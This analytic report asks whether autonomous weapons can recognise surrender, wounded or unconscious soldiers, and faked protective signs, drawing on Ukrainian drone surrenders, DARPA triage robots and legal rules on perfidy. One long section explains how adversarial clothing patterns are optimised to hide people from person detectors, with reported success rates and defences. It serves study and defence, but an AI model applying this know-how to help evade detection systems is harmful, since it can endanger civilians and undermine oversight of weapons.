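Systems can score highly on a narrow task. *Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* reports 99.09 per cent accuracy on its own test data for a drone system in which waving is a call for help. Even violent acts, which a military system would need to distinguish from surrender, have mostly appeared in staged, close-range pictures. The 2,000 images in *Eye in the Sky* (2018), which has no category for surrender, show 25 people aged 18 to 25 acting out punching, stabbing, shooting and similar attacks, filmed from 2 to 8 metres up.

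Distance would make the gesture much harder to see. On a drone 100 metres up and 100 metres to one side, the NOMAD camera, recording ordinary video 1,920 pixels wide, would show a standing man about ten pixels tall. Raising his arms half a metre above his head would add about three pixels to his height, but an arm 10 centimetres thick would be less than one pixel wide. From directly overhead, his arms would point at the camera and each hand would cover about one pixel beside his head. The drone would have to come within about 60 metres for an arm to be two pixels thick, and even then a program might not recognise the posture.

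### Surrender to drones and robots in Ukraine

Soldiers have surrendered to remotely controlled machines for decades. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island signalled their surrender to a Pioneer drone launched from the battleship USS *Missouri*, and coalition troops later landed and took them prisoner.

Ukraine has a procedure for surrendering to a drone. Under its "I Want to Live" programme, a Russian soldier contacts a hotline or chatbot and receives instructions and a meeting place. When a drone arrives, he keeps it in sight and raises both hands. The operator acknowledges him by moving the drone up and down, then flies it slowly towards Ukrainian troops while the soldier follows. If he loses sight of the drone, he waits for another.

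Humans make the judgements in this procedure. Hotline staff take the soldier's details, the drone operator checks his gesture, and troops take him into custody. Jasutis and colleagues stress that Ukrainian operators, not artificial intelligence, control the drones. The procedure's success is therefore evidence that a person can recognise surrender through a drone's camera, but it offers little evidence of whether a program could.

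The early figures are mostly for enquiries. The programme's spokesman reported more than 4,000 requests to surrender by January 2023, and Ukraine's defence ministry counted 1.2 million enquiries by February. Articles of War could not establish how many soldiers had surrendered this way, though the ministry had posted a video of one who did.

More recent reports describe actual surrenders, though they come from the warring parties and their suppliers. Khomenko reports in *Ukrainian Drone Units Forced Over 100 Russian Soldiers to Surrender This Winter* that Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, counted more than 100 Russian soldiers who surrendered to drone units during the winter of 2026. Operators watched the men through their drones and guided them to Ukrainian positions. In late January, three Russians surrendered to an armed ground robot operated by a Ukrainian brigade, according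 to the robot's manufacturer, DevDroid.

The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti has reported the practice too. Its article *Дрон помог военному ВСУ выйти к российским позициям для сдачи в плен* (2026) describes how a Russian drone helped a Ukrainian soldier reach Russian positions and surrender.

Ukraine has reported a much larger surrender, but it is weaker evidence about whether machines can recognise surrender. The CNN report *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) describes Ukraine's claim that it captured more than 250 men in an operation that used remotely controlled ground robots. CNN could not verify the claim. Ukraine's video shows soldiers on foot guarding the prisoners, some of whom describe eating bark and grass after their supplies ran out. The robots may have helped to cut the men off, but the video does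 not show that anyone surrendered to one.

None of these counts gives a miss rate, which would also require knowing how many soldiers tried to surrender to a drone and failed, including those who died in the attempt. Armies have most reason to film and publish the successful cases.

Custody may become harder to arrange as machines replace infantry. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that in some sectors at most 12 Ukrainian fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front. If they were evenly spread, each would cover between 400 and 800 metres. In November 2026, Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, described an assault in which no Ukrainian soldier was present to take prisoners. (Russian drones defeated it.)

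A soldier who surrenders to a machine in such a place may have to walk a long way to reach anyone who can take custody of him, and he may pass other drones whose operators did not see him raise his hands. Articles of War therefore raises the question of how the unit guiding him would tell friendly forces not to attack him. If the drones are autonomous, one drone's record of a surrender must reach all the others and stay matched to the right man.

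Sparrow thinks a soldier who surrenders to a machine may be entitled to rejoin the fighting if nobody comes for him within a reasonable time. Armies that know this might start to distrust every surrender to a machine.

### What changes when the surrender is unplanned

Surrender under the Ukrainian procedure would be much easier for a program to recognise than spontaneous surrender. The program would be given the place and time, and would need to recognise only one sign. The man would be facing the drone and standing still, and he would have a reason to keep his hands up until the drone acknowledged him. If the program missed him at first, the drone could fly closer and look again.

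The meeting place also changes the base rate. Suppose a classifier recognises 90 per cent of surrenders and wrongly reports surrender for 5 per cent of soldiers who are still fighting.

| Setting (invented) | Soldiers surrendering | Surrenders recognised | False reports | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed meeting place, 100 soldiers | 90 | 81 | 0 or 1 | 99% |
| Open front, 1,000 soldiers | 5 | 4 or 5 | about 50 | 8% |

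On the open front, the system would spare about 11 fighting soldiers for every surrender it recognised. A commander might respond by raising the threshold for "surrendering", but the system would then miss more surrenders. The classifier is equally good in both settings, but only at the meeting place can it err towards sparing people without sparing many fighting soldiers for each surrender it recognises.

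An agreed procedure leaves out soldiers who do not know about it, have no phone or signal, or are too badly wounded to raise both arms or follow a drone. Others cannot walk to a meeting place because their own side would stop them. In one case Khomenko describes, Russian commanders reportedly fired on one of their own men as he tried to surrender. The law still protects all these people if they clearly express their intention in some other way, so a weapon that recognised only the agreed sign would attack some of them unlawfully.

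The hardest case is a soldier who raises his hands only as the weapon approaches. Suppose an attack drone with the NOMAD lens flies at 20 metres per second. His arms become two pixels thick in the image at 60 metres, which leaves the system three seconds to recognise the gesture and turn the drone away. If it spends one second checking that he is not just shielding his face, two seconds remain. Sending the image to a human operator and waiting for an answer could use up that time.

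Sparrow compares some autonomous weapons to a torpedo, which may travel for up to 40 minutes before it hits a ship. He argues that if the crew surrenders after the launch, their deaths are a tragedy but not a war crime, because the ship was a lawful target at launch and nobody could call the torpedo back. He extends this reasoning to autonomous weapons on a "tight leash", which strike soon after launch at targets that a human has just observed.

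The comparison with a torpedo is weaker for a drone that has a working camera and can turn away until the last moment. Article 57 requires an attacker to stop an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is protected, and the drone may have recorded the person's raised hands. If its software cannot interpret them, the cause is a design decision rather than a physical limit like the torpedo's.

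A weapon on a "long leash" may search a wide area for hours and choose targets that no human has seen. The person who launches it can estimate how often it will meet surrendering soldiers and fail to recognise them, but cannot check whether any particular target has surrendered. Sparrow doubts that this estimate is enough if the duty to take precautions is owed to each individual. He also asks whether using the weapon would break the rule against ordering that there be no survivors. His answer depends on whether that rule only forbids deliberately denying people the chance to surrender, or also requires an army to keep that chance open.

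## Can a machine tell that someone is wounded or unconscious?

A machine has to work out an unconscious soldier's condition from his body because he can't signal anything, whereas a soldier who surrenders usually tries to make his intention obvious.

### Why stillness is not enough

A wound protects a soldier from attack only if it leaves him unable to defend himself. A man with a bullet in his leg who keeps firing is a lawful target, even while he pauses to reload. If he then faints from loss of blood, nobody may attack him, although the wound is the same. A machine that found every wound would still have to judge whether each wounded soldier could defend himself.

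Stillness, though an obvious clue, does not prove that a soldier is wounded or unconscious. He may be a lawful target who is asleep, hiding or aiming a rifle, or he may be dead or pretending to be. Movement does not rule out either condition, because an unconscious man may convulse, and a man who has lost the use of both hands may still be able to walk.

Judging whether a soldier is wounded or unconscious is especially urgent in the minute after a first strike. He was a lawful target before the explosion, and a second drone may already be on its way. A system that recorded the blast knocking him down has better evidence of injury than the second drone will have on arrival, but soldiers under fire also throw themselves to the ground on purpose.

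### How a robot examines a casualty

The best available evidence comes from robots for triage, the sorting of casualties by how urgently they need treatment. These robots look for many of the signs that someone is wounded or unconscious, and they are built to help the people they examine. In 2024, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, began a competition for them called the DARPA Triage Challenge.

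An entry from the University of Pennsylvania uses a drone to find casualties and wheeled robots to drive up to them (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025, *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models*). The team tested its sensors on volunteers who wore chest belts that recorded their true heart and breathing rates.

An ordinary video camera can measure a pulse because blood absorbs green light, so skin changes colour very slightly with each heartbeat. One team's robot used a program that found patches of skin, measured their greenness in about 300 frames over ten seconds, filtered out rhythms that no heart would produce, and calculated the rate. The program often failed when the robot had no clear view of skin, and it took about 45 seconds to give a result. In its first competition the team used a neural network instead, but later found that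 it tended to output 72 to 78 beats per minute whatever the true rate was, so a network like that could give a normal reading for someone who is bleeding to death.

A thermal camera can measure breathing from the changing temperature of the air around the nostrils. In the Pennsylvania tests, its readings agreed with the chest belt's about 90 per cent of the time when the person's breath and skin were at least 5 °F (about 3 °C) warmer or colder than the surroundings. The method fails when the air is close to body temperature or the camera cannot see the face.

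Radar measures the distance to the chest as it rises and falls. Breathing moves the chest more slowly and much farther than the heartbeat does, so a filter can separate the two. Radar works in the dark and doesn't need bare skin, but if the person moves, that movement can hide the heartbeat. An earlier radar that the team tried for detecting breathing also needed a clear view of the front of the chest. The heartbeat filter covers 60 to 180 beats per minute, so it could miss a heart that has slowed below 60.

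The robots also carry a loudspeaker and a directional microphone. One program transcribes the casualty's reply, and a language model classifies it as coherent or incoherent. Background noise can spoil the recording, and on a battlefield the explosion that wounded someone may also have deafened him.

A soldier lying face down in a helmet and body armour would hide his face, the front of his chest and nearly all of his skin. Even perfect readings of pulse and breathing would mainly show that he was alive, because a sleeping man also has both. To judge alertness, the Pennsylvania team looked at the eyes, the spoken reply and the position of the joints over three video frames. The joint comparison tests little more than stillness, so a man keeping still to hide would look unresponsive.

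Visible injuries were also hard to classify. On the team's own test pictures, the best of three methods was right about head wounds in 83.5 per cent of cases and about alertness of the eyes in 80.6 per cent. For severe bleeding, the best method was right in only 50.5 per cent of cases, about the same as random guessing between the two possible answers, "present" and "absent".

### Twenty casualties

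The most detailed results come from Team Chiron, led from Carnegie Mellon University, which finished fourth of 11 teams in the first round in 2024. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2026) reports how the team's robots assessed 20 simulated casualties, a mix of volunteers and medical manikins. The robots had to report nine items for each casualty, or 180 in all.

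Each recognition program checked for one sign, such as blood or open eyes. The team fed the results into a Bayesian network, a model that links conditions by probabilities. No suitable training data existed, so they set the probabilities by hand after interviewing three experts in emergency medicine. For example, they set the probability that someone with a head wound has closed eyes at 0.7. If a program detects a head wound, the network can then report closed eyes even though no camera has recorded them.

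The table shows how many answers the recognition programs gave on their own (the team's "vision-only baseline") and how many were right. With the network added, the system answered every item for 19 of the 20 casualties but never found the other one.

| Item | Answers from programs alone | Right, programs alone | Right, with expert rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Difficulty breathing | 6 | 5 | 16 |
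| Head wound | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Torso wound | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Leg wound or amputation | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| Arm wound or amputation | 14 | 3 | 8 |
| Alertness of the eyes | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Alertness of speech | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Alertness of movement | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| All 180 items | 55 (31%) | 25 (14%) | 96 (53%) |

The rules raised the share of items the system answered from 31 to 95 per cent, and the share it answered correctly from 14 to 53 per cent. When the system gave an answer, it was right 56 per cent of the time, up from 46 per cent.

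The complete system was right on 23 of 60 items in the three rows on alertness, which come closest to the legal question. All eight of its correct answers about movement were inferences, because the recognition programs had produced no readings of movement. A medic can learn from such an inference what is usually true of people with similar injuries, but an attacker needs to know whether this particular man can still fight.

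Some of these figures may understate what the method can do. Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2025) report in *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* that temporary sensor failures often caused the gaps in the programs' answers. However, the results leave out a third scenario, a plane crash, because the team's hardware failed before that scenario began.

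The scoring also encouraged guessing. In 2024, a wrong answer lost no points, so a team could only gain by answering every item. Under the 2025 rules in DARPA's *Systems Competition*, a right answer about severe bleeding earned 4 points and a wrong one lost 2, so a team that was right only one time in three would neither gain nor lose points. Encouraging guesses makes sense for triage, where a medic will examine the casualty anyway and an early guess may save a life. A weapon should abstain when its assessment is uncertain, so an increase in answers from 31 to 95 per cent is an improvement for weapons only if the extra answers are reliable.

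### Later rounds of the competition

The 2025 round added complete darkness, smoke, walking casualties and the sound of gunfire. DARPA's *Advancing the Future of Triage* lists the leading team, DART, with 728 points: 536 at the scene of a crashed C-130 transport aircraft and 192 in a night ambush. But two teams without DARPA funding, Coordinated Robotics and UAS-DTU, scored higher in the ambush than at the crash. Chiron scored 357 points in total, and one of the nine teams scored zero. The totals combine points for locating people with points for assessing them, so they can't be converted into an accuracy rate for judging alertness.

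Hughes and colleagues also changed the Pennsylvania robots for night work. The robots could no longer record ten seconds of usable video to measure the pulse, so the team switched to radar. Because movement interferes with radar, a loudspeaker was used to ask casualties to keep still. To measure breathing, the robots used the thermal camera first, then radar if the camera gave no result. The team also fitted longer lenses, having learned that assessments depended heavily on the view of the casualty and the number of pixels on the body.

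The DARPA Triage Challenge final took place in Texas in November 2026. Violante (2026), in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, reports that the University of Maryland's RoboScout team won the $1.5 million grand prize with custom-built drones and three four-legged robots. The scenario was a tornado strike on an open-air market with 54 simulated casualties, some in cars, cellars and collapsed buildings.

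The victory is good evidence that robots can help medics in a large, confusing scene, but weaker evidence that they can recognise incapacity, because the scoring rewarded much else. According to DARPA's *Systems Competition* rules for the final, 25 per cent of the score in the exercise with medics depended on the machines locating casualties quickly, 25 per cent on their initial triage, and 50 per cent on treatment and evacuation. Separate tests covered alertness and vital signs, but the vital signs test was optional.

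Even the winners may still have difficulty with unusual injuries. According to *Robot-Assisted Triage*, an earlier University of Maryland article, robots will miss casualties unlike those in their training data, including people who have lost a limb. People with such injuries are among the most likely to be defenceless in war.

### Acted injuries and worn sensors

A British project, described in *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026), has tried to assess soldiers from a drone. Healthy school cadets acted out six movements while a small drone filmed them. Four counted as injured: holding a hurt arm, holding a hurt head, limping, and walking and then collapsing. Crawling and running counted as uninjured. Each cadet also wore a chest sensor that transmitted heart rate, breathing rate, posture and movement.

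The system identified 85.7 per cent of the actions correctly from video and sensors, 71.4 per cent from video alone, and 25.6 per cent from heart rate alone. Nearly every score in the study is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests a very small test set, perhaps only seven clips. If so, the system got six clips right with video and sensors, and five with video alone. With six right out of seven, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true accuracy runs from about 42 to over 99 per cent.

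The cadets' hearts were also beating normally, whatever injury they were acting. The team therefore used a model trained on records of more than 90 intensive-care patients to alter the sensor readings for three of the actions. The altered readings for an arm injury resembled bleeding, those for a head injury resembled brain injury, and those for a collapse resembled cardiac arrest. If the team altered the test clips in the same way, the classifier may have learned to recognise the alterations, and its results would then be weak evidence that it can recognise real wounds.

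Even a perfect score would not have shown that the system could tell who is legally protected from attack. A soldier who limps or has hurt one arm may still be able to shoot, while one with shattered legs may crawl. None of the six actions was lying still, which is how a drone would often find an unconscious person. The collapse clips begin with a person walking, so they are closer to cases where a system records someone falling.

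An army can issue chest sensors to its own soldiers, and ATRACT is meant to help medics decide whom to reach first. An attacker would have no such readings from an enemy soldier and would have to rely on video, which was less accurate even in this test. Real casualties may also be harder to read than actors, who know which injury to show. A real wound may be under clothing, and someone in shock may not hold it. Ahmad and colleagues describe the system as still limited for battlefield use.

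### Watching, approaching and asking

A drone that watches for several minutes may see a motionless man shift his weight, wipe his face or reach for a rifle. Any of these would be evidence that he is conscious. Continued stillness is weaker evidence that he is unconscious, because a man hiding has a strong reason not to move while he can hear a drone.

Flying closer would make small movements visible. Breathing raises the chest by about a centimetre at most. In ordinary video from the NOMAD camera, a drone would have to be within about 12 metres for that movement to span one pixel. Software can sometimes detect movements smaller than a pixel, but Rusiecki and colleagues note that a drone's own motion can hide the chest's movement, and that such methods usually need a steady camera. A drone hovering that close would also be easy to shoot down.

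The machine could also call out and ask the man to raise a hand. If he does, he is conscious and can move an arm, and he may be able to surrender. If he doesn't, he may be unconscious, deaf, paralysed, unable to understand the language or unwilling to answer. Suppose 100 soldiers lie motionless, of whom 20 are incapacitated and 80 are hiding or resting. If half of the 80 react to the call, 60 people remain still, and the share who are incapacitated rises only from a fifth to a third. A second call would probably add less, since those who ignored the first have already chosen to keep still.

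A fast one-way munition, a drone that destroys itself when it strikes, can do almost none of this. The Pennsylvania robots stood still beside each casualty and recorded for 10 to 15 seconds, after an operator confirmed they were in the right position. At 20 metres per second, a munition covers 200 to 300 metres in that time. If it started recording from that far away with the same camera and ordinary video, a man lying on the ground would at first be at most about ten pixels long. After recording, the munition would have no time to ask a question and wait for an answer.

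Another drone could hover nearby, examine the man and pass on its findings, but the munition would have to match those findings to the right person, whose condition might have changed. Its designers could instead program it to turn away from anyone lying still. Among the 100 motionless soldiers, that rule would spare all 20 who were incapacitated, but also the 80 whom the law allows the attacker to kill.

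## How easily can people fool a person detector?

Fighters could fool a person detector without knowing how its software works. For example, if they learned that a munition turned away from anyone lying still, they would lie down whenever they heard one coming.

US Marines found several other ways to fool a detector while testing a system from Squad X, a DARPA programme that tried to warn infantry of people approaching. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story from *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. For six days, Marines walked around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh, eight of them tried to touch the sensor without setting it off, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one approached holding a stripped fir tree in front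 of him.

The story illustrates distribution shift, because the system had learned from people walking and failed on people who moved or looked different. It involves only eight Marines, one prototype and one day, so it is not a measurement. Scharre also warned that the result did not reflect what AI could do by 2023.

A person can evade a detector by walking normally through the right place. *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras* (2025) found that a detector's confidence depends on the light and on a person's distance, height and angle relative to the camera. A fixed camera's view therefore has blind spots, and someone who knew their locations could walk through them.

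### Three aims

The simplest aim is to go undetected. This is useful to a fighter crossing a field, and it is lawful because Additional Protocol I lists camouflage among the permitted ruses of war. A civilian might also want to go undetected, but the attacker would then leave her out of the estimate of civilian harm.

A fighter may instead want the system to label him as something else, such as a sheep or a civilian. False surrender and misused emblems exploit signs of legal protection in the same way. Each fighter who passes as a civilian gives the enemy a reason to trust that label less, which endangers real civilians.

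Someone may also want the system to misclassify another person. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) describes attacks that create "ghost" detections and attacks that make a tracker swap people's identities. An army could use ghosts to make its enemy waste munitions, and a gunman could use a swap to make the tracker attach his record to a bystander. A party could also try to get civilians labelled as fighters so that its enemy would kill them and take the blame. Such mislabelling is the most direct danger to protected people, but recent clothing experiments mainly measure how often the wearer goes undetected.

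### How a printed pattern hides its wearer

A detector calculates its confidence score from the colours in an image. Anyone with a copy of the detector can work out how a slight change to each colour would raise or lower that score. Engineers use the same mathematics in training to fit the detector to the pictures. In an adversarial attack, the attacker uses it to adjust the picture without changing the detector. After many small adjustments, the detector gives the picture a low score, although a human still sees a person in it.

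A pattern on clothing must keep working as the wearer turns, bends and walks into the shade, so the attacker looks for the one that does best on average:

chosen pattern = the pattern that gives the lowest average confidence for "person" across many simulated views

A print can disrupt the combinations of edges and colours that the detector responds to without hiding the wearer's outline.

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) credits Simen Thys, Wiebe Van Ranst and Toon Goedemé with making the first printed patch for hiding people from detectors, in 2019. It covered a small part of the body and worked best when it faced the camera. Other researchers made T-shirts in 2020 and, in 2022, patterns for whole outfits that worked from several sides. A 2023 version resembled ordinary camouflage. Printed patterns do not show up in thermal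 images, so attacks on thermal cameras used small heated bulbs in 2021 and insulating materials later.

### What the success rates measure

Zhang and colleagues made a shirt and trousers to defeat Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. They report that the attack succeeded in 96.06 per cent of video frames against the undefended detector (96.09 in their results table) and in at least 64.84 per cent against nine defended versions. Every percentage in the table fits a total of 128 frames, so 64.84 per cent would be 83 frames. The frames show two actors turning round about 4 metres from the camera. Frames of the same person in the same clothes are nearly repeats rather than separate attempts to get past a camera, so the test was far too imprecise to justify two decimal places.

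The measured success rate also depends on what counts as a detection. Zhang and colleagues counted the wearer as detected only if a box scored above 0.5 and passed the usual overlap test, in which the area shared by the predicted and true boxes must be at least half their combined area. An operator would still notice a badly placed box. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared stricter and looser overlap rules on computer-generated images. Under the usual rule, an older clothing pattern hid its wearer from Faster R-CNN in 62 per cent of cases, but this fell to 8 per cent when almost any overlap counted as a detection. The paper's own camouflage hid its wearer in 93 per cent of cases under both rules, so in those cases the detector had stopped marking a person there.

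An enemy may not know which detector he faces, although he could recover a copy from a crashed drone or guess that it is a public YOLO model. Yan and colleagues designed one pattern against Faster R-CNN and tested it on seven other detectors. It succeeded in 96 per cent of cases on two of them but in only 40 per cent on YOLOv3. A pattern designed against YOLOv8 succeeded in 67 per cent of cases on that model and 14 per cent on YOLOv9. Keeping the model secret can therefore protect some detectors well but others hardly at all.

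*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 86.2 per cent in fooling several detectors. The average appears to come from rendered people in street scenes. The team, some of whom work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, also made real clothes, which succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time at most viewing angles. The table gives the rendered results by distance, alongside those for a random camouflage pattern not designed to fool a detector.

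| Distance | Designed camouflage undetected | Random camouflage undetected | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 95.9% | 16.8% | 79 |
| 4.5 m | 94.4% | 24.0% | 70 |
| 6 m | 93.0% | 30.1% | 63 |
| 7.5 m | 71.8% | 30.1% | 42 |
| 9 m | 60.8% | 32.2% | 29 |

The advantage of the designed pattern shrinks quickly with distance. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers the last 9 metres in under half a second, so these results describe only the end of its flight. They matter more for a sentry camera, a ground robot or a drone with a long lens. When the NOMAD camera is 100 metres up and 100 metres to one side, each pixel of its ordinary video covers about 12 centimetres of the person. Most printed detail would blur into plain colour, and the wearer, like anyone else at that range, would have to rely on things such as dull clothes and cover.

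Few of the tests view people from steeply above. Wang and colleagues tested angles only up to 30 degrees above the horizontal, and *AdvSerial* (2026), which targets surveillance cameras, mounts its outdoor cameras 5 metres up. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025), Zhou, Chan and colleagues rendered views from 40 to 70 degrees, and the clothes they designed still hid the figure from the detector in 87 to 97 per cent of frames.

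Zhou and colleagues also measured success over time, in 200 clips of people wearing the real clothes. The wearer went undetected in 86.2 per cent of frames (coincidentally the same figure as the *AdvTiles* average), but throughout only 39.6 per cent of clips. If frames were independent, the wearer would stay hidden for 30 frames only about 1 per cent of the time. The clothes did much better because a pattern that works in one frame usually works in the next. Still, a system that needs to detect the wearer in only one frame could have done so in up to about 60 per cent of clips.

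The clothing tests measured detectors without a tracker, which could change the result in either direction. A tracker helps the wearer if it waits for several detections in a row before starting a track, but it helps the defender if it carries an existing track through a few missed frames. Dela Cruz and colleagues argue that success in single frames may therefore have little practical effect on a complete surveillance system.

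### What the defences guarantee

In adversarial training, engineers add attacked pictures to the training data, with the people correctly marked. This makes many patterns less effective but doesn't guarantee protection against a new one. The table shows how Zhang and colleagues' real clothes performed against this and some of the other defences. They designed one outfit to fool only the undefended detector and the other to fool three versions at once: the undefended detector, the adversarially trained one, and one that limits unusually strong signals inside the network.

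| Defence added to Faster R-CNN | Wearer undetected, first outfit | Wearer undetected, second outfit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| Limiting strong internal signals | 95.3% | 98.4% |
| Smoothing areas of sharp contrast | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| Suppressing areas dense with detail | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| Finding and removing patches (two programs) | 96.1% | 96.1% |

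Adversarial training looks like an almost complete solution when tested against the first outfit, but it failed on most frames of the second, whose designers had planned for this defence. A test of a defence is convincing only if the attackers know about it and have tried to beat it.

A newer kind of adversarial training did better under that condition. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combined strong local patterns with faint changes across the whole picture. Against two clothing attacks designed to beat it, Faster R-CNN trained this way reached an average precision of 60.2 and 56.4 per cent, compared with less than 1 per cent for the undefended detector. Its score on ordinary photographs fell only from 96.2 to 95.4. But another detector, DN-DETR, reached only 16.8 per cent against one of the attacks after the same training. Most of the evidence comes from rendered people, though the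 defended detector also found the wearers in most frames of four real videos.

Patch removal programs look for an area of the picture with unusual contrast or detail and blank it out before the picture reaches the detector. In Li, Zhu and colleagues' comparison, the best program raised average precision against a small printed patch from 37.3 to 64.4 per cent, but none reached 5 per cent against clothing. The two patch-finding programs in the table made no difference, which suggests that they found nothing to remove. Even if a program recognised the pattern, removing it would remove most of the person.

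Certified defences give a mathematical guarantee, but only against attacks within stated limits. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) divides the picture along a series of vertical and horizontal lines. For each line, it covers one side and runs the detector on the other. Wherever a small patch is, some of the uncovered parts will not contain it. If the detector finds enough of the object in those parts, it is guaranteed that no single patch of the stated size can hide the object. For a patch on the object that covers 1 per cent of the picture, the method could guarantee detection of only 12 to 16 per cent of objects in COCO photographs, though the detector may still find the others.

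That proof would be of little use for video from a high-flying drone. The method uses 30 lines by default, which would be at least 60 pixels apart across an ordinary video frame. A man 20 pixels long would usually fall between two lines, so any part of the picture that left out a patch on his jacket would also leave him out. Clothing that covers the whole body causes the same problem at any distance.

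An earlier method, *DetectorGuard* (2021), gives a weaker guarantee. For the objects it certifies, it will either detect part of the object or raise an alert. A weapon could hold fire whenever it received an alert, which would be safe for civilians. But fighters could protect themselves by wearing patches that set off the alert, and a commander might soon order the rule switched off.

Combining visible and thermal cameras forces an attacker to fool both, which is harder but possible. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, tested clothing designed to do this by filming five volunteers from 2 to 15 metres away, indoors and outdoors. The attack succeeded on average 99.6 per cent of the time in simulation and 71.0 per cent with physical clothing. The same detectors missed people in ordinary clothes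 9 to 20 per cent of the time, so the adversarial clothing did not cause every miss.

The three systems that combined the cameras missed the wearer in 74 to 79 per cent of real images. Two single-camera detectors missed the wearer in 61 and 64 per cent. Adding a second camera didn't solve the problem in these tests, though the comparison doesn't prove that it made matters worse, because the underlying models differed. Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest using disagreement between the cameras as a warning sign. This would help only when the clothing fools one camera and not the other.

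Attacks also target vision-language models. Yan and colleagues cite two from 2025, one that changes the lighting and another aimed at agents, such as robots, that these models control. The clothing studies tested conventional detectors, so their success rates do not apply to vision-language models. A vision-language model also could not correct a detector's miss if it examined only people whom the detector had already marked.

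### How hidden fighters endanger civilians

When fighters go undetected, the obvious response for the people using the system is to lower the confidence threshold. In an invented example, a system watches a town with 100 fighters and 900 civilians. Fifty of the fighters start to wear adversarial clothes, and the system flags only 10 of those 50.

| Situation | Fighters flagged, of 100 | Civilians flagged, of 900 | Share of flags that are right |
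|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Half the fighters in adversarial clothes | 55 | 45 | 55% |
| Same clothes, lower threshold | 73 | 135 | 35% |

The civilians have done nothing differently, but the system now flags three times as many of them. It still misses some of the fighters it used to flag.

Lowering the threshold may achieve even less than this. Average precision takes every threshold into account, and the undefended Faster R-CNN scored below 1 per cent against the rendered clothes. No threshold would have found many of those wearers without producing a very large number of false marks. Real clothes are less effective at fooling detectors, so a lower threshold would probably recover more people, but it can still add many false marks. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues found that, even without an attack, the share of correct marks fell quickly once a detector was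 finding more than 80 per cent of objects in a standard collection.

If an army's system instead detected the clothes themselves and treated them as evidence that the wearer was a fighter, it would put civilians in similar clothes at risk. Zhou and colleagues designed theirs to pass for ordinary patterned garments, and other designs resemble camouflage jackets that civilians can buy.

Adversarial clothes can also harm a fighter who has stopped fighting. A system that has not detected him may be unable to recognise that he is wounded or wants to surrender, while a human operator or a different system may still identify him as a soldier and attack. Dela Cruz and colleagues describe newer clothing whose effect the wearer can switch on when he needs it, but he cannot switch it off if he loses consciousness.

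## Can protective signs be trusted when they can be faked?

Printed patterns on clothing work by making a detector fail. A false sign of protection, such as raised hands or a red cross, can stop an attack even when every part of the system works. The system correctly recognises the sign but wrongly treats the person as protected.

### Perfidy and lawful ruses

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading the enemy to believe that he is entitled to legal protection, or must grant it, with the intent to betray that belief. The article's examples include pretending to surrender, to be incapacitated by wounds or sickness, or to be a civilian, and using the emblems or uniforms of the United Nations or a neutral state.

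The same article permits ruses of war, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. These also deceive the enemy, but not about legal protection. A gunman wearing a medic's armband relies on the enemy seeing it and obeying the law, while a soldier under a camouflage net is only trying not to be seen. An army that loses men to a false ambulance has reason to trust ambulances less afterwards, unlike one that wastes a missile on an inflatable tank.

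A man who plays dead until a drone leaves breaks Article 37 only if he uses the trick to kill, injure or capture someone. A machine would face the same false sign whether or not he did. Article 38 forbids improper use of the red cross and the flag of truce, so painting a red cross on an ammunition truck is unlawful even if nobody gets hurt.

### How false surrenders affect real ones

In 2003, Iraqis pretended to surrender in at least two ambushes, then opened fire when US Marines approached. Jasutis and colleagues report that American soldiers became much more cautious and far more likely to shoot Iraqi soldiers who behaved incorrectly while surrendering. In 2001, Sri Lanka's army chief said that the Tamil Tigers, a separatist armed group, often hid armed fighters and suicide bombers among people surrendering. As a result, he said, few of his soldiers would risk their lives to take a prisoner.

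Both accounts come from one commentary that the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, published in the first week of the Iraq invasion. The Sri Lankan general had a reason to blame the enemy for how few prisoners his army took, and many Tigers carried cyanide to avoid capture. The cases make it plausible that false surrenders endanger real ones, but they do not measure the effect, because neither account compares the number of surrenders before and after the abuse.

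A simple calculation shows why soldiers might stop trusting the sign:

share of signs that are genuine = genuine signs ÷ (genuine signs + false signs)

Suppose drones observe 20,000 soldiers, of whom 1,000 (5 per cent) wish to surrender. If 95 per cent of those 1,000 raise their hands, there are 950 genuine signs of surrender. The number of false signs depends on how many of the other 19,000 soldiers feign surrender.

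| Share of the others who feign surrender | False signs | Genuine signs | Share of signs that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
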